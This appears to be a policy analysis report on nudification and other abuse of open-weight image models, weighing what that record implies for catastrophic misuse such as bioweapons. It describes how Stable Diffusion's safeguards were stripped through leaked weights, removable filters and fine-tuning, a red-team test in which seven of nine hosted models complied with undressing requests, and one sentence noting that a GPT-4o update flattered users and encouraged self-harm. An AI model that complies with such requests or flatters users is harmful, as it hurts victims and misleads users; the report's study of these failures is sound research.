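# What harms from open AI models so far can show about catastrophic misuse

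## The record of AI-made nude images and the two arguments drawn from it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces for a given input. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and people use the model over the internet. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, which lets outsiders repurpose a model but not rebuild it from scratch.

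Since 2022, people have used open-weight image models on a large scale for nudification, which means using AI to turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image without consent. These images are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which also includes real intimate pictures made or shared without the subject's permission. This is a realized harm, one that has already happened and that researchers, police and charities have documented. Catastrophic misuse, which is so far a forecast, means deliberate use of a model that leads to mass casualties or damage on a national scale. The usual examples are a biological attack with a pandemic pathogen and a cyberattack that cripples a country's infrastructure. Critics and defenders of open release can both treat the nude images as a guide to that forecast and draw opposite lessons.

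Nudification is low-stakes next to a pandemic only in the sense that each incident harms fewer people. A fake nude typically has one victim, while a successful biological attack could kill thousands of people or more. The harm to that one victim can still be severe. *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat* (Casper, Christoffersen and Yew) describes a journalist who received death threats after a fake sex video of her spread online. Someone published her home address next to false advertisements offering her for sex; she could not eat, and she stopped writing for months. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on AI safeguards, called intimate deepfakes one of the first areas where AI was having "truly devastating" effects. Many such incidents can also add up to a great deal of suffering, most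 of it borne by women and girls.

### From DALL-E 2 to nudification apps

Fake nudes are older than generative AI. A skilled Photoshop user could put one person's face on another's body, and from 2017 onwards nudification tools became easier to find. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) judge in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that the older methods all required a lot of skill, were slow, looked unrealistic, or had some mix of these problems.

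That changed in April 2022, when OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, a model that makes near-photographic images from a short text description. OpenAI kept the weights private and added safeguards against harmful output. It filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked prompts that contained explicit content or celebrities' names, screened the finished images and suspended users who behaved suspiciously. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make nude images of particular people.

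In August a startup, Stability AI, released a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, with open weights. Stability AI had safeguards too: a licence, a sign-up procedure and a filter for sexual images. Someone leaked the weights a few days before the planned release, which made the sign-up procedure pointless. There was no practical way to enforce the licence. The filter was separate software, so anyone running a copy of the model could switch it off. The model itself could already depict nudity, because Stability AI had trained it on a weakly curated collection of web images that included pornography and child sexual abuse material.

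The early abuse mostly targeted celebrities. DreamBooth appeared in September. This technique teaches an image model what a particular person looks like from three to five photographs, so a few pictures from a social media account or a school yearbook became enough to target someone. Hobbyists trained versions of the model further on sexual images, built simple interfaces for them and shared the results. Dozens of nudification apps now package this work for customers with no technical skill.

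Openness alone does not account for this outcome. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, also with open weights, after filtering adult images out of its training data. On Civitai, the most prominent site for sharing modified image models, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 models with a sexual-content tag built on the 1.x versions and only 186 built on the 2.x versions. Users complained about the filtered model, and Stability AI seems to have gone back to training on sexual content for its next major release, SDXL, on which 19,015 of the tagged models were built. The researchers acknowledge that changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may explain part of the gap, but the gap is very large. Closed models with weak controls can also do a lot of damage. In late December 2025 people began using the image-editing feature of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's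 company xAI, to make non-consensual sexual images, at a peak of 7,751 sexualized images in an hour.

### What both sides accept about open release

People who disagree about whether developers should release model weights mostly agree about what happens when they do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which staff of Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta helped write, lists five distinctive properties of open models, including greater customizability and weaker monitoring. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same list, and its authors include people from Hugging Face, the Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute. Four properties matter for this dispute.

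- Anyone can modify the model. The main method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of new examples. It can improve a model's grasp of a neglected language, and it can also strip out a model's habit of refusing harmful requests or teach it something its developer left out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so that the realistic aim is to make this burdensome.
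- Anyone with the hardware can run the model locally. A hospital can use it without sending patients' data to an outside company. A person making fake nudes can do so on a laptop, where no one else sees the request.
- Nobody can recall the model. When an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of its own that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.
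- Nobody monitors use centrally. The developer of a closed model can look for suspicious requests and ban accounts. Once the weights are public, the developer by default sees nothing, although companies that host open models for paying customers know which models they are running and could do some of this work.

The second property is limited because not everyone who can download a model can run it. Many image models fit on a phone, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but the largest language models need expensive hardware and expertise. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), this concentrates the risk from the most capable open models among well-resourced actors.

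The benefits come from the same four properties. Independent researchers can study a model's internals, small firms can build on it without a large company's permission, and power over the technology spreads more widely. Removing the properties that worry critics would make these benefits hard to keep.

### The critics' argument

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew inferred larger dangers from AI-made nude images within months of Stable Diffusion's release. Their 2022 post was mainly about deepfakes, but they argued that even readers who did not worry much about deepfakes should be concerned, because the episode was a case study in how hard it is to keep a risky capability away from people who will misuse it. OpenAI had been careful, but it had published enough about DALL-E 2 for others to copy the idea, and in less than five months a copy was circulating with almost no effective protection. The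 three writers then asked what would happen when someone copied and released far more powerful systems.

Put into premises, and pushed as far as critics of open release sometimes push it, the argument looks like this:

1. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with safeguards, and users defeated them at scale.
2. Users could do this because the weights were public. They could modify the model, run it in private and keep it whatever Stability AI did afterwards.
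3. A more dangerous model with open weights will have the same properties.
4. So users will defeat its safeguards as well.
5. Some of those users will want to cause mass casualties, and the unguarded model will help them enough to succeed.
6. Therefore, releasing dangerous models with open weights invites catastrophe.

The 2022 post does not contain all of this argument. It says that the case "raises concerns" about more dangerous systems and that humanity "may be in trouble" if the story repeats itself, which is much weaker than the sixth line. It does not explain how a would-be attacker gets from a model to a mass-casualty event, so it does not supply the fifth premise. The longer, more policy-minded version, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, adds that the case study does not oblige anyone to oppose all public release. It calls for narrower models,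 limits on access and an honest accounting of drawbacks and benefits before release. Casper and Yew also co-wrote *Video Deepfake Abuse*, which calls open-weight models a key driver of the abuse but adds that "this does not imply open-weight models are net harmful".

The third premise is close to true by definition, and the history of Stable Diffusion supports the second quite well. The first is weaker than it looks. It is plainly right about the licence and the filter, but the filtered training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0 seems to have worked much better, so a critic who says that "safeguards failed" has to say which ones. The argument depends mostly on the fourth and fifth lines, which go beyond image models.

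### The advocates' argument

The opposing argument is harder to attribute to any one person. The version below is a reconstruction that combines claims different people have made separately.

1. Open-weight image models led to widespread abuse, much as critics had feared.
2. Once the abuse was visible, lawmakers, platforms and payment companies acted against the people who made, hosted and spread the material.
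3. This brought the harm under tolerable control, and no government had to restrict the release of weights.
4. Later harms from open-weight models will resemble this one in the respects that made the response work.
5. Therefore, governments can leave release alone and deal with later harms, catastrophic ones included, as they arise.

The closest thing to an explicit statement of this argument is a reader's comment under the 2022 post, which says that image generation "ought to be handled through legislation and law enforcement" and should not be stopped at the outset. The commenter was defending image and language models in general and did not mention pandemics or power grids.

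Kapoor and colleagues make one part of this argument more carefully. They judged that nobody could realistically stop image models from spreading, and they recommended crackdowns on models tailored for making intimate images and on the distribution of the images themselves. These measures are downstream law, which regulates those who use, host or distribute harmful tools and content but doesn't restrict the release of the model. But they said this only about intimate imagery, and they were unsure that the legislation would work. Their paper mainly argues that analysts should assess each kind of misuse separately, by asking what risk an open model adds to what closed models and older tools already make possible. Someone who follows their method would have to assess biological weapons separately before applying the same conclusion to them.

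Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts the record but does not use it this way. He wrote *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in April 2026, after Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, was followed by new calls to restrict open models. He conceded that image models are "well past the first red line", meaning non-consensual deepfakes. He still opposed any general ban, mainly because other countries would keep building open models and the country with the ban would lose its influence over them. He did not claim that the law had dealt with deepfakes, and he allowed that cyber abuse might also prove to be a line past which releasing a text model becomes "morally grey". He asked that fears about open models stay specific, and it is reasonable to ask the same of hopes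 about them.

As for the premises, there has certainly been a response. The United States has the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets the distribution of these images, and in May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from new regulation and payment processors, banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. It is doubtful that this amounts to tolerable control. Users archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, the largest general repository of open models, where some stayed up for nearly five months. The law can also reach developers, as in Arkansas, where a 2025 statute lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image model who did not have reasonable safeguards in place.

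### The dispute in the summer of 2026

The argument over open weights resumed in July 2026, this time over far more capable systems. It resumed because of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as allies in warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI signed the letter soon after it was published, and Anthropic did not sign (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Hugging Face, Lambert's Interconnects AI and Black Forest Labs, the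 developer of the Flux image models.

The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they considered prohibition the wrong response. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' models, that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that a large community of testers will find and fix weaknesses. They asked for testing and for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and warned against premature restrictions.

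Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever sought to ban open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He was blunter than the letter about the risks, saying that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the models. He proposed mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubted that broad access favours defenders, because a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence against it would take years even in the best case.

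Neither the letter nor the reply mentions deepfakes. This is a slightly awkward omission for the letter, since its signatories wanted demonstrated harms to guide protection, and non-consensual imagery is among the best-demonstrated harms from open models. The record of these images still matters to both positions. The letter's approach depends heavily on whether a society can wait for a harm and still respond in time, and the nude images are the best-documented trial of waiting. Amodei wants testing before release, and the value of that depends heavily on whether a developer who finds a danger can build a safeguard that still works after release. Image models are the longest trial of such safeguards available.

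The two arguments also conflict less directly than their conclusions suggest. An advocate of downstream law can accept that users will strip the safeguards from every open model, and a critic can accept that the law has done some good for victims of nudification. They disagree about which lessons from fake nude images apply to mass-casualty attacks. The critic's argument holds only if safeguards also fail in models with dangerous knowledge, and if a failed safeguard is enough, or nearly enough, for someone to carry out an attack. The advocate's argument holds only if the response to nudification has worked, and if a catastrophe is the kind of harm that a society can deal with after it has happened.

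## What the record counts, and what it leaves out

Both arguments start from the fact that people have abused open-weight image models on a large scale. It is hard to say how large, because nobody can count fake nude images directly, and many never leave private devices and chats. Researchers instead count things that are easier to see, such as website visits, requests typed into a tool, customised models on a download site and reports to a child-protection hotline. Any of these can rise or fall without the number of images or victims doing the same.

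### Visits to nudification sites

An early and much-cited figure comes from Graphika, a company that maps online communities. In *A Revealing Picture*, Lakatos (2023) identified 34 providers of nudification services whose websites received over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, according to estimates from the web traffic firm Similarweb. He also found 1,280 posts and comments on Reddit and X linking to such services for 2022, and more than 32,100 for 2023 up to September.

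The link count measures advertising, and a few operators can produce a lot of it. Many of the accounts Lakatos saw showed signs of automation. A later Graphika report, Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, describes about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated or inauthentic, that posted more than 74,000 times to promote a single service between April 2025 and February 2026. A jump in links could therefore reflect one company's marketing campaign.

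The largest recent count of visitors comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harms. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 websites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. ISD's list differs too much from Graphika's, which had 24 million visitors, to conclude that the audience grew by two thirds in under three years. ISD searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", followed the links it found, added sites that people had linked to on social media, and checked by hand that each site could make sexualized images. It included face-swap tools, clothes changers and general image editors without adequate safeguards, whereas Patane counts a service only if it clearly offers or advertises fake intimate images of real people.

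The length of the list affects the traffic total, as a rough comparison of averages shows. Graphika's 34 providers averaged about 700,000 visitors each. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* covered 31 sites in May 2025 and reported almost 21 million monthly visits, or about 680,000 per site. For the 2026 list, ISD had traffic data on 160 of the 181 sites, which averaged about 250,000 visitors. The longer list evidently included many smaller sites, and a longer search in 2023 might well have found more than 24 million visitors.

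The figures also count different things, including visits, unique visitors and downloads. The ten biggest sites on ISD's 2026 list received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. This is more than the monthly number of unique visitors to all 181 sites, because one person can make several visits. Someone who uses three different sites probably counts as three unique visitors in the total. Similarweb's figures are modelled estimates, so ISD treats them as a guide to scale and proportion. ISD's researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how often a visit produces one. ISD also cites the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which counted more than 705 million downloads of nudification apps from Apple's and Google's stores. That number is so far above the website traffic that it probably includes many general-purpose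 apps that can also undress people in images.

Three lists of nudification sites from different years each show monthly traffic in the tens of millions, although at least two of them rely on Similarweb's estimates. Nudification is a mass-market service, and an error of a factor of two in any of the totals would not change that. ISD found some sites selling pictures for as little as a dollar.

### Requests on Hugging Face

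A visitor count cannot show what people want from a tool. In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, published an unusually direct attempt to find out. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests involving Spaces, small web applications on Hugging Face that let anyone try a model in a browser without installing it.

For the first, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories of generative task on 25 June. They then used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% had code to check the finished output, and none had code to check prompts or uploaded pictures. In a letter to Hugging Face, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) put the sample at nearly 500 Spaces, so the 3% is about 15. The method could miss safeguards built into a model.

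The researchers then tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, a small sample but the ones a visitor would see first. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for the "same pose, same face, but topless". Seven complied, though the researchers had not tried any tricks to get round a refusal. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

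In the last test, AI Forensics set up decoy image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of all requests, 73% were classed as sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture. That is about 655 requests, or 61% of the total. Of the people targeted, 95% were women. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognizable person, so most targets were not celebrities. Bouchaud and Semenzin also found that 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 53, targeted a minor. A follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives the share of requests involving children as up to 4.5%, without explaining the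 difference.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as nudification tools. But the figure could also be too high. People whose requests Gemini and ChatGPT refuse have a motive to look elsewhere, so Hugging Face may attract an unusual share of them. Someone who got an error message may also have reworded the request and tried again, which would add to the total if the researchers removed only exact duplicates. The researchers also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. The experiment is good evidence that many users of free, unmoderated image editors want to undress women in pictures. It doesn't show what share of all open-model use is abusive, because people who run a model on their own computers or use it for work would not have used the decoys.

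### Reports about children

The steepest rises in the record concern children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, a hotline to which American online platforms must report suspected child sexual abuse material. In January 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

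The last figure is a badly misleading measure of AI-made images. Of the 1.5 million reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that police could act on. Amazon had been checking data that it might use to train models against a database of known abuse images. According to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, every match was to known material showing real victims. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes a company spokesperson who said 99.97% of Amazon's reports came from such scans. The reporting form has only one box for "Generative AI", so old photographs in a training set went into the same category as newly made fakes.

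Much of this is Amazon's own account, but NCMEC supports the main point. Its data page describes the 1.1 million reports as detections of potential abuse material in training datasets. Fallon McNulty, the head of the CyberTipline, called the volume "really an outlier" in an interview quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), and complained that Amazon had told NCMEC almost nothing about where the material came from. Amazon's scanning therefore did produce much of the 2025 rise, and the company accounts for almost three quarters of the year's total.

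Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, still six times the figure for 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* and *Generative AI* break them down. Just over 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and more than 30,000 concerned users who had tried to generate it. Another 145,000 or so involved people using AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file, and included no text prompt. About 12,000 were more finds in training data, and 3,000 concerned other kinds of exploitation, such as through chatbots. More than 200,000 did not contain enough information for NCMEC to know how anyone had used AI. The 1.5 million reports shrink to anything from 7,000 to a few hundred thousand, depending on which categories one includes.

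The same system also misses a lot. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that reported them had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC added the option to mark a file as AI-generated in October 2023, so 2024 was the first full year platforms could use it. Some of the jump from 4,700 to 67,000 reports may therefore be due to the change in the form. Kamachee and colleagues caution that the AI-related reports also cover things like grooming guides. The reports exclude adult victims, who are outside the CyberTipline's remit.

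The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to have it removed, reported a 26,362% rise in photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025. That is about 265 times as many videos, which is plausible only if there were very few to begin with. Some of the increase is surely real, because convincing video generators only became widely available in that period. But IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) relies mainly on the charity's own findings, so the count depends on where its analysts look. IWF also cannot isolate nudification, which is only one of several ways to make such material.

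### How far open weights explain the abuse

None of these counts separates the effect of open weights from the effects of missing safeguards and easy distribution. The usual attempt to separate them compares DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion, and it partly supports the critics of open release. But the two models differed in their training data and other safeguards as well as in whether their weights were open, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered. The evidence is also uneven, because outsiders can count modified versions of Stable Diffusion on a public website, while only OpenAI could see what people were asking DALL-E 2 to make.

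Stable Diffusion 2.0, the open model with filtered training data, comes closer to a controlled comparison. Civitai users tagged 199 times as many models as sexual for the 1.x versions as for the 2.x versions, but that number overstates the filter's effect on how people used the model. Kamachee and colleagues also give the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models, which was 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x. These ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models for 1.x and about 930 for 2.x. Hobbyists therefore built far fewer models of any kind on the filtered version, which accounts for a factor of about 80 in the gap. The lower ratio of sexual to non-sexual models accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

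The two factors are probably connected. Some users said on Reddit that people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not make sexual images, and their departure may have led much of the hobbyist community to leave too. But it is hard to credit the filter with preventing abuse, because the 1.x versions remained available and people who wanted fake nudes could keep using them. The comparison is strong evidence that a filtered open model attracts little misuse of its own, but only weak evidence that the total number of fake nudes fell.

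The newer evidence on video has a similar limit. Kamachee and colleagues searched for ten families of open-weight video models, all popular on Hugging Face in October 2025, on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. Two families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the search hits on the sexual forums and 40% on the general ones. On Civitai and the archive, Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the hits for sexual models and 41% of the others. Misuse is concentrated in a few models, so the choices of a few developers could affect a large part of it.

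Popularity explains some of the concentration, though. Among finished videos on Civitai, Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the sexual ones, but also for 91% of the rest. The researchers used sexual content in general as a proxy for non-consensual content, which they could not identify reliably from search results. All ten model families were open, so the ranking can show which open models people misuse most, but not whether people misuse open models more than closed ones. Alibaba's technical report says, in a single sentence without details, that the company filtered its training data for sexual content. People still made sexual videos with Wan 2.x, so a stated safeguard may not be effective.

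The researchers checked one closed system, Grok, in November 2025, a few weeks before the mass misuse of its image editing. Sexual content was less prominent for Grok, relative to other content, than for Wan 2.x or Stable Video Diffusion. According to the Hungarian news site 444, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. That averages more than 11,000 images an hour.

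That average is higher than the peak of 7,751 an hour that Kamachee and colleagues cite for the same episode. An average can't exceed a peak, so the two estimates must use different samples or definitions of a sexualized image, or at least one is wrong. ISD counted requests instead, and found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and the start of April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. It searched public posts for particular keywords, so it would have missed requests worded differently or made in private. "Sexualized" is also a wider category than "nude", and includes pictures of women in skimpier clothes or degrading poses. Even if the estimate of three million is several times too high, Grok, a closed model, produced abuse on a scale that would be remarkable for any open model.

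| System | Weights | Safeguards | How people reached it | Known sexual misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Closed | Filtered training data, checks on prompts and images, account suspensions | OpenAI's own service | No known large-scale use for fake nudes |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Open | Removable filter, unenforceable licence | Downloads, sharing sites, apps | 37,075 models tagged as sexual on Civitai |
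| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Open | Filtered training data | Downloads, sharing sites | 186 models tagged as sexual on Civitai |
| Grok, around New Year 2026 | Closed | Weak controls on image editing | A feature of the social network X | An estimated three million sexualized images in eleven days |

In these four cases, misuse follows the strength of the safeguards more closely than the openness of the weights. Four cases with different units of measurement can't settle the question, and the two factors interact, since users can remove some safeguards from an open model and add abilities to it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants made to reproduce a particular person's likeness, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women, including Instagram users with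 fewer than 10,000 followers. This is the most direct evidence of what open weights contribute, because nobody could have built and shared these variants without access to the underlying models. With closed weights, the developer keeps control and can use it well or badly. X restricted Grok's image editing within weeks, and ISD found that Grok appeared to have stopped complying, although people still posted 15,000 such requests in March.

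Distribution is a separate factor. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate rarely needs model weights, because a website will make one from an uploaded photograph. Lakatos judged that open-source image models were the main reason for the industry's growth, since they let more companies sell realistic fakes cheaply. He also thought that without these companies, customers would have to run a model themselves, which takes time and sometimes money. He did not measure this, but the mechanism is plausible. This reliance on websites also means that search engines, payment companies and social networks help determine how far an open model's harm spreads. A quarter of visits to the ten biggest sites in ISD's sample came from ordinary search results, and YouTube sent them 1.8 million visits in three months. With Grok, the tool and the audience were both on X, where people typically posted their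 requests as replies to pictures that women had shared themselves.

Hugging Face Spaces run open models on the company's own infrastructure, so the company could test and moderate them much as the owner of a closed model can. After the AI Forensics report, some people objected that this was not feasible because each Space runs whatever code its creator wrote. Bouchaud and Faddoul replied that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use the same software framework, which lets an outside program send them test requests automatically. They built such a program, and it found several Spaces that would digitally undress people in images. Even with moderation, users could still download the models and run them at home, but fewer would take the trouble.

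Some of the abuse does not depend on recent open-weight models. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, trace it to open-source face-swapping and undressing programs from 2017 onwards, such as DeepFaceLab and DeepNude, which support nearly 200 nudification tools. These programs were trained on far less data than Stable Diffusion and often make visibly fake images, which can still harm the person shown. The visitor counts are not broken down by the software each site uses, so some of the 40 million monthly visitors may have used tools that a ban on releasing Stable Diffusion would not have affected.

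### The number of victims and the harm avoided

Nobody knows how many people have been victims of nudification. ISD explicitly did not try to quantify its scale or harm. Site visits and model variants don't show the number either, because one visitor may target nobody or fifty people, and many of the 35,000 variants may depict the same celebrity. Published material is a poor guide too. Indicator's research collection, *Synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery*, summarizes Catherine Han and colleagues' study of MrDeepFakes, once the largest site for sexual deepfakes. In November 2023 the site hosted 43,000 videos with 1.5 billion views, in which the researchers could identify 3,803 people. The ten most targeted celebrities each appeared in 400 to 900 videos. But the requests AI Forensics recorded overwhelmingly concerned people who were not famous, and pictures of them are more likely to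 circulate in a group chat than on a public website.

Surveys can reach some of these victims. In a survey by Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 reported that someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. Indicator estimates that this amounts to about a million teenagers, on what it calls a conservative reading, and adds that even a tenth of that would be a huge number. A survey can miss victims who never learn that a fake exists, and it can overcount because some respondents may be wrong about how an image was made. This one also covers only one age group in one country. Still, it is a better basis for estimating the number of victims than any of the traffic figures, because respondents report whether they were targeted.

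The harm that safeguards have prevented is even harder to estimate. Outsiders can't count the images that were never made because a safeguard blocked the prompt, or because a customer gave up when a site disappeared from search results. The record also doesn't show what keeping the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.x closed would have achieved, because we don't know how many of its users would have turned to DeepNude, how many would have waited for another company to release a similar model, and how many would have done nothing.

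## Which steps towards a catastrophe the record informs

A biological attack or a crippling cyberattack would take more steps than making a fake nude, and the record of AI-made nudes may be evidence about only some of those steps. Security analysts often divide the risk of terrorism in a similar way, into threat, vulnerability and consequences, a split that the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed. A forecast about open-weight models needs a slightly finer division.

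### Six conditions for a catastrophe

For the misuse of an open-weight model to end in mass casualties, roughly six things have to happen:

1. A developer releases a model with a dangerous capability, such as guiding someone through the production of a pathogen.
2. Someone removes its safeguards.
3. A person or group willing to cause mass casualties gets the unguarded model.
4. They obtain the materials they need, or find vulnerable targets.
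5. They carry out the attack.
6. Defences, such as vaccines or backup systems, fail to contain the damage.

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of six conditional probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before it, follows from the definition of conditional probability, so people can disagree only about the numbers and the choice of steps. With invented values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the product is 0.0021, or 0.21% over the forecast period. This figure excludes attacks that involve a closed model or no AI at all.

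The values depend heavily on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that developers often leave the attacker implicit when they assess misuse, and proposes describing potential attackers by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The values for the fourth and fifth steps would be very different for a lone amateur and a state weapons programme, and a forecast that combines, say, an amateur's motives with a laboratory's skills doesn't describe any real attacker.

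For nudification, most of the steps are trivial.

| Step | Nudification | Mass-casualty attack | Does the record inform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Stable Diffusion 1.x could depict nudity from the start | Uncertain, and changing with each generation of models | Partly: it suggests that filtering training data can keep an ability weak |
| Safeguards removed | Users switched off the filter and ignored the licence | Depends on the model and the safeguard | Yes, as far as the models are alike |
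| Willing actor gets the model | Very many people want fake nudes | Very few people want mass casualties | Partly: it shows how modified models spread |
| Materials or targets | One photograph | Pathogens and equipment, or vulnerable computer systems | No |
| Attack carried out | A few clicks | Skilled work over a long period, with a risk of getting caught | No |
| Defences fail | Almost nothing stops someone from making the image | Vaccines, quarantine, software patches, backups | Barely: it shows how fast platforms and lawmakers react |

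The record is more useful on the third step than the difference in motives suggests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and points out that they don't work in isolation. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Nudification apps developed in much this way, and a would-be attacker may not need the skill to remove safeguards either. But the record can't show how many such attackers there are.

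The record also provides no evidence about materials and execution, where many of the defences against a biological attack lie. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in favour of open release, lists fertilizer vendors, synthetic biology companies and financial services among those who can stop an attacker, whatever he learns from a model. Fake nudes have no equivalent, since nobody controls the supply of photographs. The commentary's point about where the defences are still stands, but its claim in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages looks much weaker now. By February 2026, as Zhang reports, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

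### How far the record can move a forecast

Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true by its probability if the second is true. To update a forecast, forecasters multiply the odds by this ratio. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence for the first hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

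Widespread abuse of image models should barely change a forecast of whether open-weight models will lead to a catastrophe in the next 20 years, because it was to be expected either way. Demand already existed. Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot, reported in 2020, that made over 100,000 sexualized images of women with older techniques. Even someone who thought AI-assisted bioweapons were a fantasy should have predicted that a free, realistic image generator would produce many more. If the probability of this abuse was 98% in a world heading for catastrophe and 95% in a world that is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and a forecast of 1% rises to 1.03%.

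The strongest evidence in the record for a critic of open release is narrower: users defeated the safeguards. A catastrophe by the route above requires this step, so evidence about it bears more directly on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thought it 70% likely that someone would strip the safeguards from a dangerous open model, and became certain of it after seeing the record. The second factor in the product would rise from 0.7 to 1 while the others stayed the same, so the invented forecast would rise from 0.21% to 0.30%, a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

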